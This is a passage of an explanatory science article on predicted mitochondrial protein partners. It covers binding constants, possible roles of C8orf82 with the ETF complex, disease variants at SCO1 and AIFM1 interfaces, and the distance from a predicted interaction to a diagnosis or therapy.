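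Biochemists describe the strength of binding with the dissociation constant, Kd, which is lower for proteins that bind more tightly. If one protein's partner is present in excess at concentration C, then at equilibrium:

share of the protein that is bound = C / (C + Kd)

Rothemann and colleagues measured a Kd of about 0.44 micromolar for AK2A and AIFM1. The table compares that pair with an invented, weaker-binding pair, using invented concentrations.

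| Pair | Kd | Share bound at 5 micromolar | Share bound after 100-fold dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK2A and AIFM1 | 0.44 micromolar | 92% | 10% |
| Invented handover pair | 50 micromolar | 9% | 0.1% |

In practice, the difference can be even larger, because tight complexes usually take longer to fall apart. AK2A and AIFM1 stayed together while Rothemann and colleagues separated the cell's proteins by size. A handover pair could separate completely during the first wash.

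The proteins may also bind only in a particular chemical state. AK2A binds AIFM1 only if AIFM1 has first bound NADH, a molecule that carries electrons, so an experiment without NADH would miss the interaction. COX17 and SCO1 may bind best when COX17 is carrying copper and SCO1 is not. AlphaFold-Multimer does not model such states.

Prediction does not easily solve this problem either, because Zhang found both AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold2-PPI less reliable for small interfaces, which are common in weak and brief interactions.

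### C8orf82: one partner, several possible functions

Zhang's human map includes a prediction that the uncharacterized protein C8orf82 binds ETF, the same complex that Floyd and colleagues studied with LYRM5. ETF consists of two proteins, ETFA and ETFB. It uses a helper molecule called FAD to carry electrons towards the respiratory chain from at least 13 enzymes, including some that break down fats and amino acids. NCBI, the US center for biotechnology data, lists one recognizable domain in C8orf82, but the domain's function is also unknown.

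Some laboratory evidence supports the prediction, but it doesn't show that C8orf82 and ETFB touch each other. BioGRID lists the two proteins as neighbors in the 2020 BioID map, and they also appeared together in an affinity purification experiment.

Zhang suggests that C8orf82 could be a chaperone or scaffold that helps ETF assemble, or a subunit that regulates ETF in certain metabolic conditions. C8orf82 might instead be an enzyme that passes electrons to ETF. The table shows how two experiments could help distinguish these roles.

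| Possible role | ETF in cells without C8orf82 | Effect of adding purified C8orf82 to finished ETF |
|---|---|---|
| Helps ETF assemble | Too little finished ETF | Little or none |
| Regulates ETF | Normal amount, abnormal activity | Activity changes |
| Passes electrons to ETF | Normal amount and activity with other enzymes | ETF receives electrons if C8orf82 has the right fuel |

A shortage of ETF could mean either that C8orf82 helps to build it or that C8orf82 protects it afterwards. To find out which, researchers could remove C8orf82 quickly and follow the ETF that the cells have already made. C8orf82 probably protects ETF if the existing supply disappears faster than usual, but probably helps with assembly if that supply lasts as long as usual and the cells stop producing more. A chaperone might bind ETFA or ETFB alone, while a scaffold should hold both at once.

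A normal result in cells grown on glucose would not rule out a regulatory role, because cells may need C8orf82 only when they burn fat or run short of food. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with different fuels.

ETF's other partners show how hard it is to guess the answer. When Floyd and colleagues purified LYRM5 with ETF, the complex lacked the yellow color that FAD normally gives it. When they added increasing amounts of LYRM5 to working ETF, the ETF released its FAD and its activity fell steadily, reaching zero at four LYRM5 molecules per ETF. Floyd and colleagues favor the idea that ETF has a second, unknown function that does not involve carrying electrons, but LYRM5 might instead help the cell replace damaged FAD or shut down idle ETF.

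METTL20 affects ETF in another way, by attaching methyl groups to two lysines in ETFB. *Human seven-β-strand (METTL) methyltransferases* reports that this inhibits ETF in a test tube. Mice without the enzyme burned more fat and produced more heat. If C8orf82 also modifies ETF chemically, mass spectrometry could detect the change, but researchers would need to look for it.

### Disease variants at interfaces

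Patients' mutations can provide another clue. Researchers use the structure of a complex to list the residues in each protein that are close to the other protein, then check whether any known disease variants change those residues. Zhang mapped about 16,000 disease-linked changes, 15.3% of the total, to known or predicted interfaces, including the one between C8orf82 and ETF.

That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many residues are at interfaces. Suppose a protein has 20 disease variants and 15% of its residues are at an interface. If the variants occurred at random positions, about three would be at the interface, so finding three there would mean little. Finding eight or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Even then, the variants might cause disease because the interface overlaps with another important part of the protein, such as the site where it binds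 FAD.

One patient had a variant of SCO1 with leucine instead of proline at position 174, next to the part of the protein that holds copper. In yeast experiments, SCO1 with this change bound copper normally but did not receive it properly from COX17. COX17 may bind the altered protein too weakly, or the two may bind as strongly as normal but in a position that prevents the copper from moving across. Measuring how strongly the purified proteins bind would help distinguish these explanations.

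Other variants may damage the whole protein. *Endocrinological features and epileptic encephalopathy in COX deficiency due to SCO1 mutations* (Barbato, Gori and colleagues, 2024) describes three patients with two previously unreported SCO1 variants. Two programs predicted that both variants make the protein's fold less stable. A misfolded SCO1 will probably bind its partners poorly, but it will also lose any functions that do not depend on them. It is often unclear whether a variant is harmful. Barbato and colleagues classify four of the nine patient variants they list as being of uncertain significance.

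Rothemann and colleagues found that AK2A binds the same part of AIFM1 as CHCHD4, a protein that helps others to enter and fold in the intermembrane space. CHCHD4 binds more tightly and can displace AK2A. A mutation there could therefore cause disease by disrupting energy metabolism, protein import or both, and clear evidence that it disrupts an interface might not show which.

A variant elsewhere in AIFM1 can also weaken its binding to CHCHD4. Ferrer, Pedrón and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and molecular characterization of a novel pathogenic AIFM1 E336K mutation*, studied a man with progressive nerve damage and hearing loss whose mutation is in the part of AIFM1 that binds NADH. The altered protein bound CHCHD4 less well, but it was also less stable and held both FAD and NADH poorly. AIFM1 needs NADH to form the pairs that bind CHCHD4, so the weaker binding may result from these other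 defects. It is unclear how much of the disease the weaker binding causes.

Stronger evidence would come from a variant that affects only the binding, followed by a second mutation that restores it. For example, if a patient's variant replaces a positive residue with a negative one, researchers could make the opposite change in the partner. If the altered proteins bind again and the cells recover, the loss of binding very likely caused the defect.

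Deep mutational scanning can measure the effects of thousands of variants in one protein, which can help researchers find suitable ones to test. Sung and colleagues used it on a protein that helps assemble complex I. Researchers can use these data to see whether changes at an interface tend to be harmful, but they still need to test whether the harm comes from altered binding or altered stability.

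### From a partner to a diagnosis or a drug

The Texas A&M news release presents the predicted interactions as a possible source of diagnostic and therapeutic targets. Diagnosis is the nearer prospect, because if an uncharacterized protein seems to bind a complex I assembly factor, geneticists can check its gene in patients with unexplained complex I deficiency. Floyd and colleagues wrote in 2016 that 45–60% of confirmed deficiencies in complexes I, II and III had no genetic explanation.

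A single candidate gene may explain few cases of a disease. The team sequenced NDUFAF8 in 125 patients with complex I deficiency and found no variants that were likely to cause disease. They then examined RNA from the cells of 96 patients with mitochondrial disease and found one patient with 80% less NDUFAF8 RNA than expected. This patient's muscle had low complex I activity, but the available skin cells did not, so the team could not test whether adding the gene would repair the defect.

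Before a predicted interaction can lead to a treatment, researchers must confirm it, show that the disease depends on it, and work out what change would help the patient. They then need to develop a drug or gene therapy that makes this change in the right tissue, and test its safety and benefit in animals and people. Most drugs that act on a protein block something it does, but many inherited mitochondrial diseases result from a protein that does too little. A drug that restores lost binding is generally harder to design than one that blocks a protein's activity.

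Knowing a protein's function may allow researchers to bypass the protein instead of repairing its binding to a partner. For instance, extra copper restored respiration in yeast that lacked COA6. Doctors already give copper compounds to newborns with certain inherited defects in copper transport, according to Lutsenko and colleagues. These treatments supply the copper that the faulty protein should have delivered.

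But biologists have known about SCO1 disease since 2000, and they understand SCO1 much better than most of the proteins in a new catalogue. In 2024, Caron-Godon and colleagues still found no proven therapy for the vast majority of complex IV deficiencies. Barbato and colleagues gave their three patients hormones and seizure drugs for the consequences of the disease. They counted only nine reported patients with SCO1 disease, including their own. One had died at five days old and another was alive at 35. With so few patients and such different outcomes, even a promising drug would be difficult to test.
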